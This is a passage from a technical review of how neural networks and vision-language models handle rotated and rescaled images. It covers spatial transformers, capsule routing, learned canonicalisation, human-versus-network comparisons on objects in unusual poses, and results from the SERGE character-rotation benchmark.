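Finnveden and colleagues had rotated the digits by random angles of up to 90° in either direction, which gives a spread, measured as a standard deviation, of about 52°. The network that warps feature maps had therefore hardly straightened them. It still made fewer errors than the ordinary CNN, and the researchers could not explain why. A lower error rate is thus not enough to show that a spatial transformer has straightened its input. Even the best network left a spread of 19°, so its classifier still had to recognise digits at different angles.

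The disadvantage of warping feature maps instead of the picture grows with depth. On images of house numbers, a network that warped the feature maps after the eighth layer had an error rate of 4.00%, slightly higher than the 3.88% for a network with no transformer. A network that estimated the pose from the same depth but warped the picture had an error rate of 3.26%, though networks of this kind take longer to train.

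### Capsule networks

*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) describes a network that represents a digit's pose instead of removing it. A capsule is a group of units whose outputs form a vector. The vector's length gives the probability that a certain part or object is present, and its direction describes properties such as position, skew and stroke thickness.

Each capsule for a part predicts the vector of every object that might contain the part, by multiplying its own vector by a learned matrix. The capsules for a bar and a stem should predict the same vector for a 7 if the picture shows one, and conflicting vectors if it shows something else. When a digit tilts, the predictions of all its parts are meant to change together and so continue to agree.

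A procedure called routing by agreement strengthens the matching predictions. For each object, the network adds up the parts' predictions, using weights that start out equal and total 1 for each part. It then shrinks the sum s to a vector v of the same direction whose length is below 1:

length of v = |s|² / (1 + |s|²)

The scalar product of v with each prediction measures how well the two agree. The network adds this number to a running score for that part and object, and recalculates the weights so that each is proportional to e raised to its score.

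With two parts and two possible objects, a 7 and a 4, all the weights start at 0.5. Both parts predict the vector (2, 0) for the 7, but for the 4 one predicts (2, 0) and the other (−2, 0). The weighted sum for the 7 is (2, 0), which shrinks to (0.8, 0), while the sum for the 4 is zero. The agreement is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 for the 7 and 0 for the 4, so each part's weight for the 7 rises to e^1.6 / (e^1.6 + 1), or 0.83. In the next round the 7's vector has a length of about 0.92. Sabour and colleagues used three rounds, which the network must repeat for every picture it reads, not only in training.

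To test tolerance of affine changes, Sabour and colleagues trained a capsule network and a CNN on MNIST digits placed at random on a 40-by-40-pixel canvas. They stopped the capsule network's training early so that the two were about equally accurate on undistorted digits (99.23% and 99.22%). Both networks then read the affNIST digits, which have small affine distortions that neither had trained on. The capsule network scored 79% and the CNN 66%, a difference that general accuracy doesn't explain.

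It is less clear that routing does. The CNN differed in other ways too, such as its use of max pooling. The capsule network was also trained to redraw each digit from its final vector, which makes the vector more likely to record the digit's pose. On ordinary MNIST, three rounds of routing were no better than one when the network was trained without redrawing (error rates of 0.35% and 0.34%), and slightly better when it was trained with it (0.25% and 0.29%).

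An accuracy of 79% is also low in absolute terms. Mu and Gilmer's simple CNN had error rates below 1% on skewed, resized and rotated digits after training on the same distortion, though their test set was different. Later capsule networks raised the accuracy to as much as the 97.69% mentioned earlier. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) still lists affNIST among the main evidence for the design.

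### Straightening pictures for pretrained networks

Large networks are expensive to train, and few tolerate rotation over the full circle. Recent work on straightening addresses this with a separate program that turns the picture upright, which can let a finished network handle rotated pictures without retraining. Kaba and co-workers proposed learned canonicalisation in 2023, and Mondal and co-workers applied it to large pretrained models in the same year. They found that the function that selects the pose was hard to train. The pose must also be estimated more accurately, because a pretrained classifier needs upright pictures and a consistent error of 40° is no longer acceptable.

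Artificial mental rotation (AMR), a method from 2025, simplifies the task by handling only in-plane rotation. A small add-on uses features from five depths of a pretrained network to estimate the picture's rotation as one of 360 angles. Software turns the picture back by that angle, and the unchanged network then classifies it. The add-on needs no labels for training because most photographs are upright to begin with. A program turns them by random angles, and the add-on learns to recover the angle. Despite its name, AMR works in a different order from people, who seem to recognise a tilted letter before they turn it.

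The table shows accuracy averaged over several networks on photographs rotated by angles across the full 360 degrees. AMR's developers masked the corners of every picture so the border would not reveal the angle of rotation.

| Photographs | Upright | Rotated | Rotated, network trained on rotated copies | Rotated, with AMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.0% | 50.1% | 64.0% | 71.6% |
| Stanford Cars | 86.7% | 16.5% | 61.8% | 79.6% |
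| Oxford Pet | 74.1% | 48.3% | 60.3% | 71.2% |

Training with rotated copies might have come closer to AMR if it had run longer, since each network was trained for the same number of passes with and without the copies. The vision transformer, which tends to need more data than a CNN, gained only about 4 points on ImageNet from rotated copies but 21 from AMR.

For digits, AMR has almost no advantage over training on rotated copies. On MNIST digits at random angles, an 18-layer ResNet scored 48% with neither, 97.8% after training on rotated copies, and 98.1% with AMR. AMR's error rate of 1.9% is more than twice that of Weiler and Cesa's best networks with built-in rotation, though the training conditions differed.

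AMR also has two drawbacks. Each picture passes through the network twice, which reduced the speed of the 18-layer ResNet from 1,970 to 700 pictures per second. The add-on also sometimes turns a picture that was already upright. Across three ResNets, this lowered accuracy on upright ImageNet photographs from 74.6% to 72.8%. AMR therefore improves overall accuracy only if more than about 7.5% of the pictures are rotated. That threshold assumes rotation by any angle. It would be higher for handwriting that leans by only a few degrees, because a slight tilt reduces accuracy less.

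### How accurately a network can estimate an angle

Angles are circular, so a network that outputs a single number treats 359° and 1° as far apart, though they differ by only 2°. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (Woehrer, 2026) compared several ways around this problem on 16 pretrained networks. The most accurate method was usually to choose among 360 one-degree bins, as AMR does, provided that training also gave some credit for neighbouring bins. When training treated the bins as unrelated categories, some networks failed to learn the task at all.

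The best combination had an average error of 0.81° when trained on only 1,474 photographs, all with a clear upright direction. On COCO, a larger and more varied collection of everyday scenes, the best average error was 3.76°, compared with 6.09° for the strongest earlier model. An error of 3.76° would move the top of a 20-pixel digit by about two thirds of a pixel.

Some networks had appeared to do better on COCO by using a shortcut. JPEG, the usual file format for photographs, compresses a picture in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which leaves a faint grid. When a program rotates a stored photograph to make a training example, the grid turns too, and a network can use it to estimate the angle. When Woehrer saved the rotated test pictures as JPEG files again, which covered the tilted grid with an upright one, one model's average error rose from 2.84° to 24.45°.

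He confirmed the cause by stamping photographs with a grid set 20° off the angle of the scene. Two models followed the grid in 97% of cases, but still chose the correct quarter of the circle about 90% of the time. They had used the picture's content for the rough orientation and the grid for the exact angle. Re-saving each training picture after rotating it largely removed the shortcut, and the 3.76° figure comes from a model trained this way.

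AMR's add-on also trained on photographs that software had rotated, so it could have learned something similar. To check, its developers printed seven photographs, turned each print to 12 angles and photographed it with a camera. A 50-layer ResNet labelled 57% of these 84 pictures correctly on its own and 96% with AMR. This suggests the add-on uses the picture's content, although seven photographs are a small sample and a classifier can tolerate an error of several degrees.

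### When the estimate is wrong

An average error can hide the most harmful mistakes. An estimator that is exact for 98% of pictures and upside down for the other 2% has an average error of 3.6°, the same as one that is always wrong by 3.6°. A constant error of 3.6° would hardly affect digit recognition, but turning digits upside down would change some readable ones into different digits. A 6 tilted by 20° is easy to read, but if the program turns it a further 160° instead of 20° back, the classifier receives a neat 9, and nothing in the image shows the mistake. A quarter turn also makes an N into a Z, and half a turn makes a W into an M.

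In some typefaces, a 6 turned upside down is identical to a 9. When one of these digits appears alone, better training can't help a network tell which it is, because the image contains no information about which way up it is. Trying several angles and keeping the one with the highest classifier confidence doesn't help either, since the digit is a perfect 6 at one angle and a perfect 9 at another.

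Writers must form most sixes and nines differently enough to tell apart even when the digits are rotated to any angle. If the two were indistinguishable, even the best possible network would misread half of them, and its error rate on all ten digits would be about 10%. Weiler and Cesa's networks had an error rate of around 0.8%.

For ordinary handwriting, the simplest precaution is to limit how far the program can rotate the image. Jaderberg and colleagues turned digits by at most 90° in either direction, and over that range a 6 and a 9 coincide only at the two extremes. With a limit of 45° they never coincide, but the program will then misread any digit that really is upside down. Estimating one angle for a whole line of writing is safer than estimating one for each character, because a neighbouring 4 or 7 shows which way up the line is. Even this can fail with short numbers, since a printed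 68 turned upside down reads as 89.

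## People and networks on objects in unusual poses

A program can straighten a rotated flat picture, but not an object rotated in three dimensions. People recognise such objects almost perfectly if they have time to look. Networks that match people on blurred or noisy photographs have done much worse than people on objects in unusual poses, though one 2024 vision-language model came close to human accuracy.

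### Label changes from frame to frame

Most large tests of robustness measure only networks, not people. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-P, which tests how consistently a classifier labels a slowly changing picture. A program turns each ImageNet test photograph into ten short clips of more than 30 frames. One clip slides the photograph left by a pixel per frame, one gradually rotates it, one gradually changes its size, and one, called "tilt", imitates a slight change of viewpoint in three dimensions. The other six involve noise, blur, snow and brightness.

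The flip probability is the share of pairs of consecutive frames between which the label changes. Some kinds of clip are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide this number by the flip probability of AlexNet, a CNN from 2012, and call the result the flip rate. The last column of the table is the product of the two numbers before it, which gives the flip probability of ResNet-50.

| Clip | AlexNet, flip probability | ResNet-50, flip rate | ResNet-50, flip probability |
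|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 11.0% | 44% | 4.8% |
| Rotation | 13.1% | 52% | 6.8% |
| Tilt | 7.1% | 57% | 4.0% |
| Scaling | 23.5% | 48% | 11.3% |

Over 30 steps of gradual scaling, ResNet-50 therefore changes its label 3.4 times on average. The figures for rotation and scaling agree with Zhang's for the same network before he added blurring. More accurate networks are not always steadier. VGG-19 misclassified more ordinary photographs than ResNet-50 (27.6% against 23.9%), but its flip rate was slightly lower for translation and only slightly higher for the other three transformations.

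Hendrycks and Dietterich assume that people would not keep changing their minds during such a clip. They are surely right for most photographs, but ImageNet-P has no human scores, so it can't show how far networks are behind people.

### Photographs seen for a fifth of a second

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) had people and networks sort photographs into 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. They distorted the photographs in twelve ways, including noise, blur, low contrast and quarter turns. People saw each photograph for 200 ms, followed by a noise pattern. The short exposure and the noise pattern were meant to make the comparison fairer by limiting the signals that the brain's later visual areas send back to earlier ones, because a network passes a picture through its layers only once, in one direction.

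Three CNNs trained on ImageNet did about as well as people when only the colours changed, but worse on all the other distortions, and much worse on rotation, blur and noise. The researchers also trained versions of ResNet-50 on distorted pictures. On photographs rotated by 90°, people scored 78.5%, a network trained on ordinary photographs scored 36.5%, and one trained on photographs rotated this way scored 89.0%. No network trained without rotated pictures scored above 44%, whatever other distortions it was trained on. Augmentation works very well for the distortion it covers but does little for others, as Mu and Gilmer also found with digits.

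By 2021 the best networks had caught up with people on this kind of test. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 networks with 90 people on 17 sets of distorted pictures, again shown for 200 ms. The best networks matched or exceeded people on most of the sets, including rotation. The size of the training set, which ranged from one million pictures to about a billion, made the most difference. A network trained with the Noisy Student method, which uses some labels generated by another network, did much better than people overall. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) also reports significantly better results for this method on ImageNet-P.

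Noisy Student training includes rotated and skewed copies of the pictures, so that network had already seen rotation. Most of the other distortions change colour or texture and leave an object's parts where they were. People might also have done better with more than 200 ms to look at each picture, as Geirhos and his co-workers acknowledge. Networks trained against pixel noise did badly on rotation here too, and a quarter turn lowered their accuracy by 50%.

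### Whether people and networks miss the same pictures

Two viewers can be equally accurate and still misread entirely different pictures. Error consistency measures how far their mistakes coincide. Suppose the viewers' accuracies are p and q. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right or both wrong on a share of the pictures equal to

c_exp = p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − q)

If c_obs is the share on which they really are both right or both wrong, the error consistency is

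κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

κ is 1 if the two viewers miss exactly the same pictures and about 0 if their errors coincide only by chance. The correction for chance matters most for accurate viewers, because they agree on most pictures by chance alone. If two viewers each misread five pictures in 100, with none in common, they are both right on 90. Their observed agreement, c_obs, is 0.90, slightly below the 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 expected by chance, so κ is −0.05. If they share three of their five errors, c_obs is 0.96 and κ is 0.58.

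In the 2021 comparison, networks tended to get the same pictures wrong as one another, but different ones from people. More accurate networks made more human-like errors on five of the 17 sets, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred pictures, but not on the other twelve, which included rotation.

Training data seems to influence a network's errors more than its design does. On sketches, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which have quite different designs, had an error consistency of 0.74 when both had trained on ImageNet. Two copies of ResNet-50 had an error consistency of only 0.44 when one had trained on photographs repainted in the style of various artworks.

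### Fifty-one objects in unusual poses

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, changed the kind of distortion and the time limit. They collected three-dimensional computer models of 51 kinds of object, such as a canoe, a corkscrew and a fire engine, and used a program to draw each one upright and in 180 random poses, without a background.

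They chose among these poses using EfficientNet-L2, a network trained by the Noisy Student method. Abbas and Deny (2023), in *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, had found it the most robust of 38 networks. For each object, Ollikka and colleagues kept one rotated pose that EfficientNet labelled correctly and one that it mislabelled. EfficientNet made no mistakes on six objects, so the final set had 147 pictures: 51 upright, 51 rotated and correctly labelled, and 45 rotated and mislabelled. Viewers chose between two names, the right one and a wrong one that EfficientNet had rated highly.

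The 24 human observers were Finnish students. Half of them saw each picture for 40 ms and half for 150 ms. Flickering coloured squares followed for half a second, and then the two names appeared. Everyone later repeated the task with the same pictures and no time limit, and took two seconds on average.

| Viewer | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
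| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

The five vision networks were large CNNs and transformers, one trained on 3.6 billion pictures. The best of them labelled only 70.1% of the rotated objects correctly. The same networks scored between 91% and 100% when the objects were within 10° of upright, so the artificial look of the test pictures was not the main problem.

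Guessing between two names gives 50% accuracy. If a viewer guesses at random whenever it fails to recognise an object, an accuracy of a means that it recognised a share of 2a − 1. That share is 34% for the networks, 40% for people at 40 ms, and 77% for people at 150 ms. The estimate for the networks is probably a little low, because the wrong name was one that a network rated as plausible.

Among the vision-language models, only the two Geminis were close to people. All the models, including Claude and GPT-4o, receive the names together with the picture and can check each name against it, so this alone does not explain Gemini's higher accuracy. Google may have trained Gemini on more rotated objects, or even on these ones, since computer models of the objects were available online, but Ollikka and colleagues could not tell which. Claude 3 Opus scored below the guessing rate, perhaps in part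 because the researchers counted any reply other than the two names as wrong. Rewording the question lowered Gemini's accuracy on the poses that EfficientNet had mislabelled from 95% to 91%, so differences of a few points between a model and people mean little.

These VLMs all date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them several times, so the scores can't be used to judge current models. Models released within months of one another could differ by 50 points on this task while doing almost equally well on upright objects.

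### The choice of pictures

Nearly half of the rotated pictures were in the set because a network had mislabelled them, which could make networks look worse than they are. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) describes a case in which the choice of pictures reversed the result. Ullman and co-workers had cropped photographs step by step until most people could no longer recognise the object. The last small crop lowered people's success rate by 71 percentage points on average, but computer programs' by only 14. When a machine chose the crops, its accuracy dropped sharply and people's hardly changed.

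Ollikka and colleagues therefore looked at the two groups of rotated pictures separately. The five networks scored 80.0% on the pictures that EfficientNet had labelled correctly and 54.2% on the others. People's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. Even on the pictures selected in their favour, the networks scored about 20 points lower than people.

Neither group represents random poses, but a weighted average of the two gives a rough estimate for them. Ollikka and colleagues put EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses at 14.5%, based on the earlier work by Abbas and Deny. With these weights, the networks' accuracy would be 0.855 × 80.0 + 0.145 × 54.2, or about 76%. The selection of poses would then have widened the gap between networks and unhurried people from about 23 points to 32.

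Al-Tahan, Shayanfar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to object rotation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested people and networks on pictures of 176 objects from 16 categories, systematically rotated in depth. Fifteen people saw each picture for 200 ms, followed by a mask. They were consistently more accurate than the networks, but both were less accurate when objects were seen from the side, and less accurate still when objects were seen from above or below. Training method explained roughly 20% of the variation between networks, and the number of training pictures explained roughly 15%. Whether a network was a CNN or a transformer made little difference.

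In both experiments, networks also shared errors with one another much more than with people. In the Finnish study, this was true even of people who saw the pictures for only 40 ms and were about as accurate as the networks. All five networks took a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs look like matches, while most people got it right. The networks did better on a jellyfish, perhaps because they recognised the pattern on its surface, while people in a hurry often chose the wrong name. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that hurried people depend on an object's overall structure and networks on its details. This is plausible but based on a handful of examples, and they note that testing it would require changing an object's texture separately from its shape.

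The missing background probably did not put the networks at a disadvantage. When Abbas and Deny removed the natural backgrounds from their own pictures, the best networks became more accurate on rotated objects.

### Rotation in the plane and in depth

The poses in the Finnish study mixed in-plane rotation with rotation in depth, so the results can't be compared directly with those for tilted letters. Abbas and Deny had separated the two by turning each of 17 objects about one axis at a time. They drew the objects at many angles against two suitable backgrounds and a plain grey one, making 27,540 pictures of unusual poses. Accuracy on these was lower than on objects within 10° of upright by 29.5 points on average, by 14.5 for EfficientNet-L2 and by 45.5 for the weakest network.

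Rotating an object within the picture plane caused serious problems for all the networks. For most of them, it was only slightly easier than rotation in depth. Rotation in depth caused the most trouble at 90°, when the camera may be facing the end or the underside of an object. An upside-down object was easier than one turned by 90°, possibly because it often has much the same outline as an upright one.

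The Noisy Student networks tolerated rotation of the whole picture very well, presumably because they had trained on rotated pictures. They did worse when the object turned but the background stayed upright. Weaker networks did better with the background upright than with the whole picture rotated. Abbas and Deny think the weaker networks relied on familiar scenery to identify the object, while the stronger ones did worse because the object and scenery didn't match. A test that rotates whole photographs can therefore overestimate how well a network will recognise an object that has fallen over.

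Augmentation is also harder for rotation in depth. A program can rotate a picture to any angle, but it needs a second photograph or a three-dimensional model to show the object from below. Collecting either for hundreds of millions of objects is impractical.

### Rotation combined with scaling

Abbas and Deny next turned the objects about all three axes at once, against a grey background. Accuracy was 6 to 16.5 points lower than when they turned the objects about a single axis. When they also changed the objects' size, accuracy was 24.5 to 78.2 points lower than for usual poses, and even the best network was right only 75% of the time.

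A simple formula predicted most of these results:

P(correct when rotated and scaled) = P(correct when rotated) × P(correct when scaled)

A network that is right on 80% of rotated objects and 90% of scaled ones should be right on 72% of objects with both changes, the product of the two accuracies. If accuracies also multiply for further changes, five changes at 90% each would reduce accuracy to 59%, so a network that tolerates each change fairly well could still fail often in a scene that combines several.

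The formula applies to average accuracy, not worst-case accuracy. For the standard MNIST network in the MIT experiments, multiplying the worst-case accuracies for shifts and for rotations gives 64%, but the measured worst-case accuracy for both together was 26%, because a search over both covers many more combinations.

The networks lost less accuracy on real photographs of objects from various sides. Abbas and Deny tested them on 10,000 frames from videos that people had made by walking around everyday objects. Average accuracy was 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same categories, and four networks trained on very large data sets did nearly as well on the frames as on the photographs. Someone who walks around a chair films its back and sides but seldom its underside, so these videos contain few very unusual views. They are a better guide to everyday errors than the artificial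 poses, which are more useful for predicting errors after an accident, when a vehicle may be lying on its roof.

### Why extra time helps people

People's accuracy on rotated objects rose from 69.8% at 40 ms to 88.4% at 150 ms and 98.9% with no time limit. Apart from differences between the two groups of students, the first increase must come from the longer exposure, because nothing else in the task changed. The second is harder to interpret because, with no time limit, the names were on the screen from the start, no flickering squares followed the picture, and the students had already seen each picture once. Someone who already knows that the object must be either a stretcher or a matchstick has a better idea of what to look for. Ollikka and colleagues expect the earlier viewing to have had a negligible effect, since the task was so easy without a time limit.

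One of three proposed explanations for why more viewing time helps is that the brain gathers evidence gradually. Coarse shapes and fine details reach the visual cortex at different times, and the signals are noisy, so a longer look gives a more complete and reliable picture.

Feedback within the visual system could also be responsible. For about the first 80 ms, signals travel mainly from earlier areas to later ones. Later areas then begin to send signals back, which seems to help people group the parts of an object and fill in what is hidden. A mask after 40 ms would interrupt this feedback before it had properly begun, but a mask after 150 ms would leave time for some of it. This is compatible with the first explanation, since feedback may be how the brain gathers the evidence.

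The third possibility is an exchange with other parts of the brain, including those that direct the eyes from one part of an object to another. This exchange takes at least 150 ms to begin, so it can't explain the improvement between 40 and 150 ms, though it could contribute to the rest.

None of the three requires people to rotate the object in their minds, but older evidence suggests that they may do something similar. Jolicoeur found in 1985 that the further a drawing of an everyday object was turned from upright, the longer people took to name it. By contrast, angle has little effect on how long people take to name a single letter. Most networks do no extra processing for a rotated object because they perform the same number of steps for every picture.

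Differences in viewing time also help to reconcile the studies. Geirhos and his co-workers found that the best networks had caught up with people who had 200 ms to view each image. That is a reasonable test of the brain's first rapid response, but people normally look longer at a picture they find confusing.

### Newer networks

More recent work suggests that a network with the right training can match people at judging shape from different viewpoints. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, tested VGGT, a transformer that learns from sets of pictures taken at different places in the same scene. It is trained to predict how far away each point is and where each camera was.

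The task was to find the odd one out among three pictures, two of one object from different sides and one of another object. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100, VGGT scored 83.0 without any training on this task, and people scored 78.9, a difference that was not statistically significant. DINOv2, which VGGT uses as its first stage, scored only 28.5 on its own.

VGGT's confidence also predicted which trials people would find difficult. People were right 63.0% of the time on the trials where VGGT was least confident and 92.5% of the time where it was most confident. The layer at which its answer settled predicted how long people took to respond. So a network with a fixed number of steps may still have something like human reaction times, with harder comparisons needing more of its layers.

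However, VGGT only had to compare pictures it received together. To name an overturned fire engine, a viewer must match it to a category learned mostly from upright examples, and Bonnen and colleagues did not test this kind of matching.

A model that scores well on familiar objects may still handle rotation poorly in other tasks. *Decoupling the components of geometric understanding in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports a test of a Gemini model on geometry problems that involve comparing shapes at different angles. The angle had no significant effect on people's performance. Gemini did nearly as well as people at 90°, worse at other angles, and very badly when each example had a different random angle. Plain geometric figures lack distinctive parts like the ladder that often lets a viewer recognise a fire engine in any pose.

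## Rotated and rescaled handwriting in vision-language models

A vision-language model may read a tilted letter correctly but fail to judge whether one picture is a rotated copy of another, or to predict what a word will look like upside down. Reading matters most for handwriting, but researchers have mostly tested comparison and prediction. On pairs of rotated handwritten English letters, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Nine people who took a shorter version of the test made no mistakes.

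### Comparing two pictures of a character

These results come from SERGE, a benchmark that Qiu and colleagues published in 2026. In its rotation task, a model is given two pictures and answers the question "If I rotate the first image, can I get the second image?" In half of the pairs, the second picture is the first one rotated by 10° to 90°, in steps of 10°. In the other half, the second picture shows a different character, also rotated.

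The handwritten English set has one example of each of the 52 capital and small letters. Qiu and colleagues also used the same letters in Times New Roman and one example of each Omniglot character. They never used the capital and small forms of one letter as a "different" pair, because "same" would also be a reasonable answer.

Half the pairs in this task match, so a model that always answers "yes" or always answers "no" scores 50%. Accuracy therefore means little without the true positive rate, the share of matching pairs that the model accepts, and the true negative rate, the share of non-matching pairs that it rejects. Accuracy here is the average of the two rates.

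| Model | Characters | True positive rate | True negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Handwritten English | 39.1% | 96.6% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Times New Roman | 53.4% | 95.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Omniglot | 70.2% | 80.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Handwritten English | 37.0% | 99.6% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Times New Roman | 78.6% | 100% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Omniglot | 55.1% | 98.7% | 76.9% |
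| Qwen3-VL-30B | Handwritten English | 12.0% | 100% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Handwritten English | 0% | 100% | 50.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Handwritten English | 94.2% | 31.4% | 62.8% |

The 52 handwritten letters at nine angles make 468 matching pairs. GPT-5.2 accepted only 183 of them and Gemini 173. They wrongly accepted 16 and 2 of the 468 non-matching pairs, respectively, so nearly all their errors were missed matches. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "no" to every pair, while InternVL3.5-8B answered "yes" to most of them. InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy is only five points below GPT-5.2's, although its errors are mostly wrongly accepted pairs rather than missed matches.

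Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiarity with the characters. Gemini's high score on Times New Roman fits this, but both GPT-5.2 and Gemini did worse on handwritten English than on Omniglot, most of which comes from much rarer scripts. Familiarity may have misled the models. When Gemini compared two pictures of a printed C, it named the letter in its written reasoning before considering the rotation, whereas for a Gujarati character it described the strokes. A model that names each picture separately may take a tilted, untidy N for a Z and answer "no". A few odd letter shapes could also have lowered the scores, since the handwritten set has only one example of each letter.

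### The human comparison

The nine participants answered the same question about 60 pairs from five scripts (Times New Roman, handwritten English, Greek, Armenian and Malayalam) and got every pair right. They took an average of 2.3 seconds for Times New Roman, 2.5 for handwritten English and 2.9 for Malayalam, so unfamiliar characters slowed them only slightly.

The small number of pairs limits this result more than the small number of people does. If the 60 pairs were evenly divided, only 12 were of handwritten English. If one handwritten pair in ten is difficult for people, a random sample of 12 would contain no difficult pairs 28% of the time. The study therefore can't show that people would be perfect on the whole benchmark.

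The result is still strong evidence of a large gap. Someone with a 68% chance of answering each pair correctly would get 12 in a row right only about 1% of the time, but all nine people did. It also agrees with the older experiments in which adults named tilted letters with hardly any errors.

### Wording and worked examples

A strong tendency to answer "no" can mean that a model has misunderstood the question. To check this, Qiu and colleagues tested three wordings of the question on two of the models. Gemini's accuracy on handwritten English stayed between 67% and 70%, so its errors don't depend on the phrasing.

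Wording mattered much more for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. When the question asked it to choose between "the same character, but one is a rotated version" and "different characters", its accuracy on Times New Roman rose from 53% to 90%, with no false matches. The original wording had hidden most of the model's ability with printed letters. On handwritten English, accuracy rose from 61% to 77%, but the model accepted 46% of the non-matching pairs as matches.

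The researchers also tested prompts with added examples on six Omniglot scripts of 24 to 47 characters each. One version contained two solved examples, a matching pair and a non-matching pair. Another showed two characters in a grid, each at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. All the examples came from other scripts. The table combines the results for the six scripts because each is too small to give reliable percentages.

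| Model | Prompt | True positive rate | True negative rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | No examples | 28% | 94% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | Two solved examples | 79% | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | Rotation grids | 89% | 66% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No examples | 42% | 99% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Two solved examples | 31% | 93% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rotation grids | 52% | 90% | 71% |
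| Qwen3-VL-30B | No examples | 1% | 100% | 51% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Two solved examples | 70% | 78% | 74% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | Rotation grids | 81% | 40% | 61% |

Qiu and colleagues emphasise the false alarms and conclude that neither method gives a model a robust grasp of rotation. That is fair for the grids, which mostly made Qwen3-VL-30B answer "yes" more often regardless of the pair, but it seems too harsh on GPT-5.2, whose accuracy rose by 22 points after two examples. Two examples can hardly teach a model to compare shapes, so GPT-5.2 probably had much of this ability already and was too strict about what counted as a match. Gemini's accuracy, by contrast, fell by eight points.

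### Changes of size and identical pictures

SERGE's scale task shrinks the second character to 90%, 50%, 30% or 10% of its size and surrounds it with white to keep the picture the same size. The model is told to ignore differences in size and judge whether the two pictures show the same character. All six main models scored above 95% on handwritten English, including 98.1% for GPT-5.2 and 96.6% for Gemini. On Omniglot they scored between 74% and 83%.

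The models therefore did well on handwritten English when the size changed but poorly when the angle changed. Part of this difference may come from the prompts, because asking whether two images show the same character is more natural than asking whether rotating one image produces the other.

The lower Omniglot scores look like an effect of familiarity, and the results for individual scripts partly support this. Qwen2.5-VL-7B accepted 71% of the matching pairs in Greek but only 4% in Braille. However, Braille may also be harder because its characters differ only in the positions of a few small dots, which are easily lost when the picture shrinks. Qiu and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.18) between the intricacy of a script's outlines and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy. They gave people only the rotation task, so it is unclear how many of the smallest characters a person could match.

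As a control, the researchers showed the models pairs of identical pictures mixed with pairs of different characters. All six models scored at least 99% on handwritten English, and five scored between 96.7% and 99.7% on Omniglot. So most of the models can compare two unfamiliar characters when neither has been rotated or resized. The exception, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, classified 37% of the identical Omniglot pairs as different, so its failures on rotated characters can't all be due to rotation.

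### Information in the vision encoder

A VLM's language model writes its answer from the features that the encoder produces. Qiu and colleagues found that these features change little for tilts of up to 30°. They also tested whether the features contain the angle itself by training a linear classifier, which only computes weighted sums of the features, to choose among the nine angles from 10° to 90° for pairs of Omniglot pictures. On scripts outside its training set, the classifier was right 83% of the time with features from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder and 93% of the time with features from DINOv2. Guessing would be right 11% of the time.

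Qwen2.5-VL-7B itself scored only 51% on rotated Omniglot characters, so it evidently makes little use of this information. However, the classifier had an easier task, since it trained on labelled angles and saw only matching pairs. It never had to decide whether two characters were the same. High similarity between an R and a tilted R doesn't help much with that decision if an R and a tilted K are also similar.

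A training experiment gives better evidence that the encoder is not the main obstacle. The researchers left Qwen2.5-VL-7B's encoder unchanged and trained only its language model, using 3,729 sketches with captions such as "The image shows a sketch of a dog." None of the training concerned rotation. On a separate set of 200 sketches, the model's true positive rate in the rotation task rose from 13% to 82%, and the model still rejected every non-matching pair. The encoder must already have supplied enough information for these comparisons. The sketches covered only seven kinds of object, such as dogs and guitars, so the same training might not work for letters.

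### Naming an object and judging its rotation

Qiu and colleagues used these seven categories to compare how well models name objects with how well they judge rotation. They showed each model a picture and a copy turned by 90°, 180° or 270°, and asked it to choose the object's name from the seven. Every model was right at least 94% of the time, even on sketches. Qwen3-VL-8B named all the photographed objects correctly, but when asked whether one photograph was a rotation of the other, it accepted fewer than 1% of the matching pairs.

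A model can therefore do poorly on the rotation question and still recognise what is in the pictures. The naming scores don't prove that it can recognise a rotated object, because it may have relied on the upright picture, which was also in view. GPT-5.2 was good at both tasks, scoring 99.5% on rotation with photographs and 92.3% with sketches, so its difficulty with handwritten letters is not a general inability to understand the question.

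### Telling which way a picture is turned

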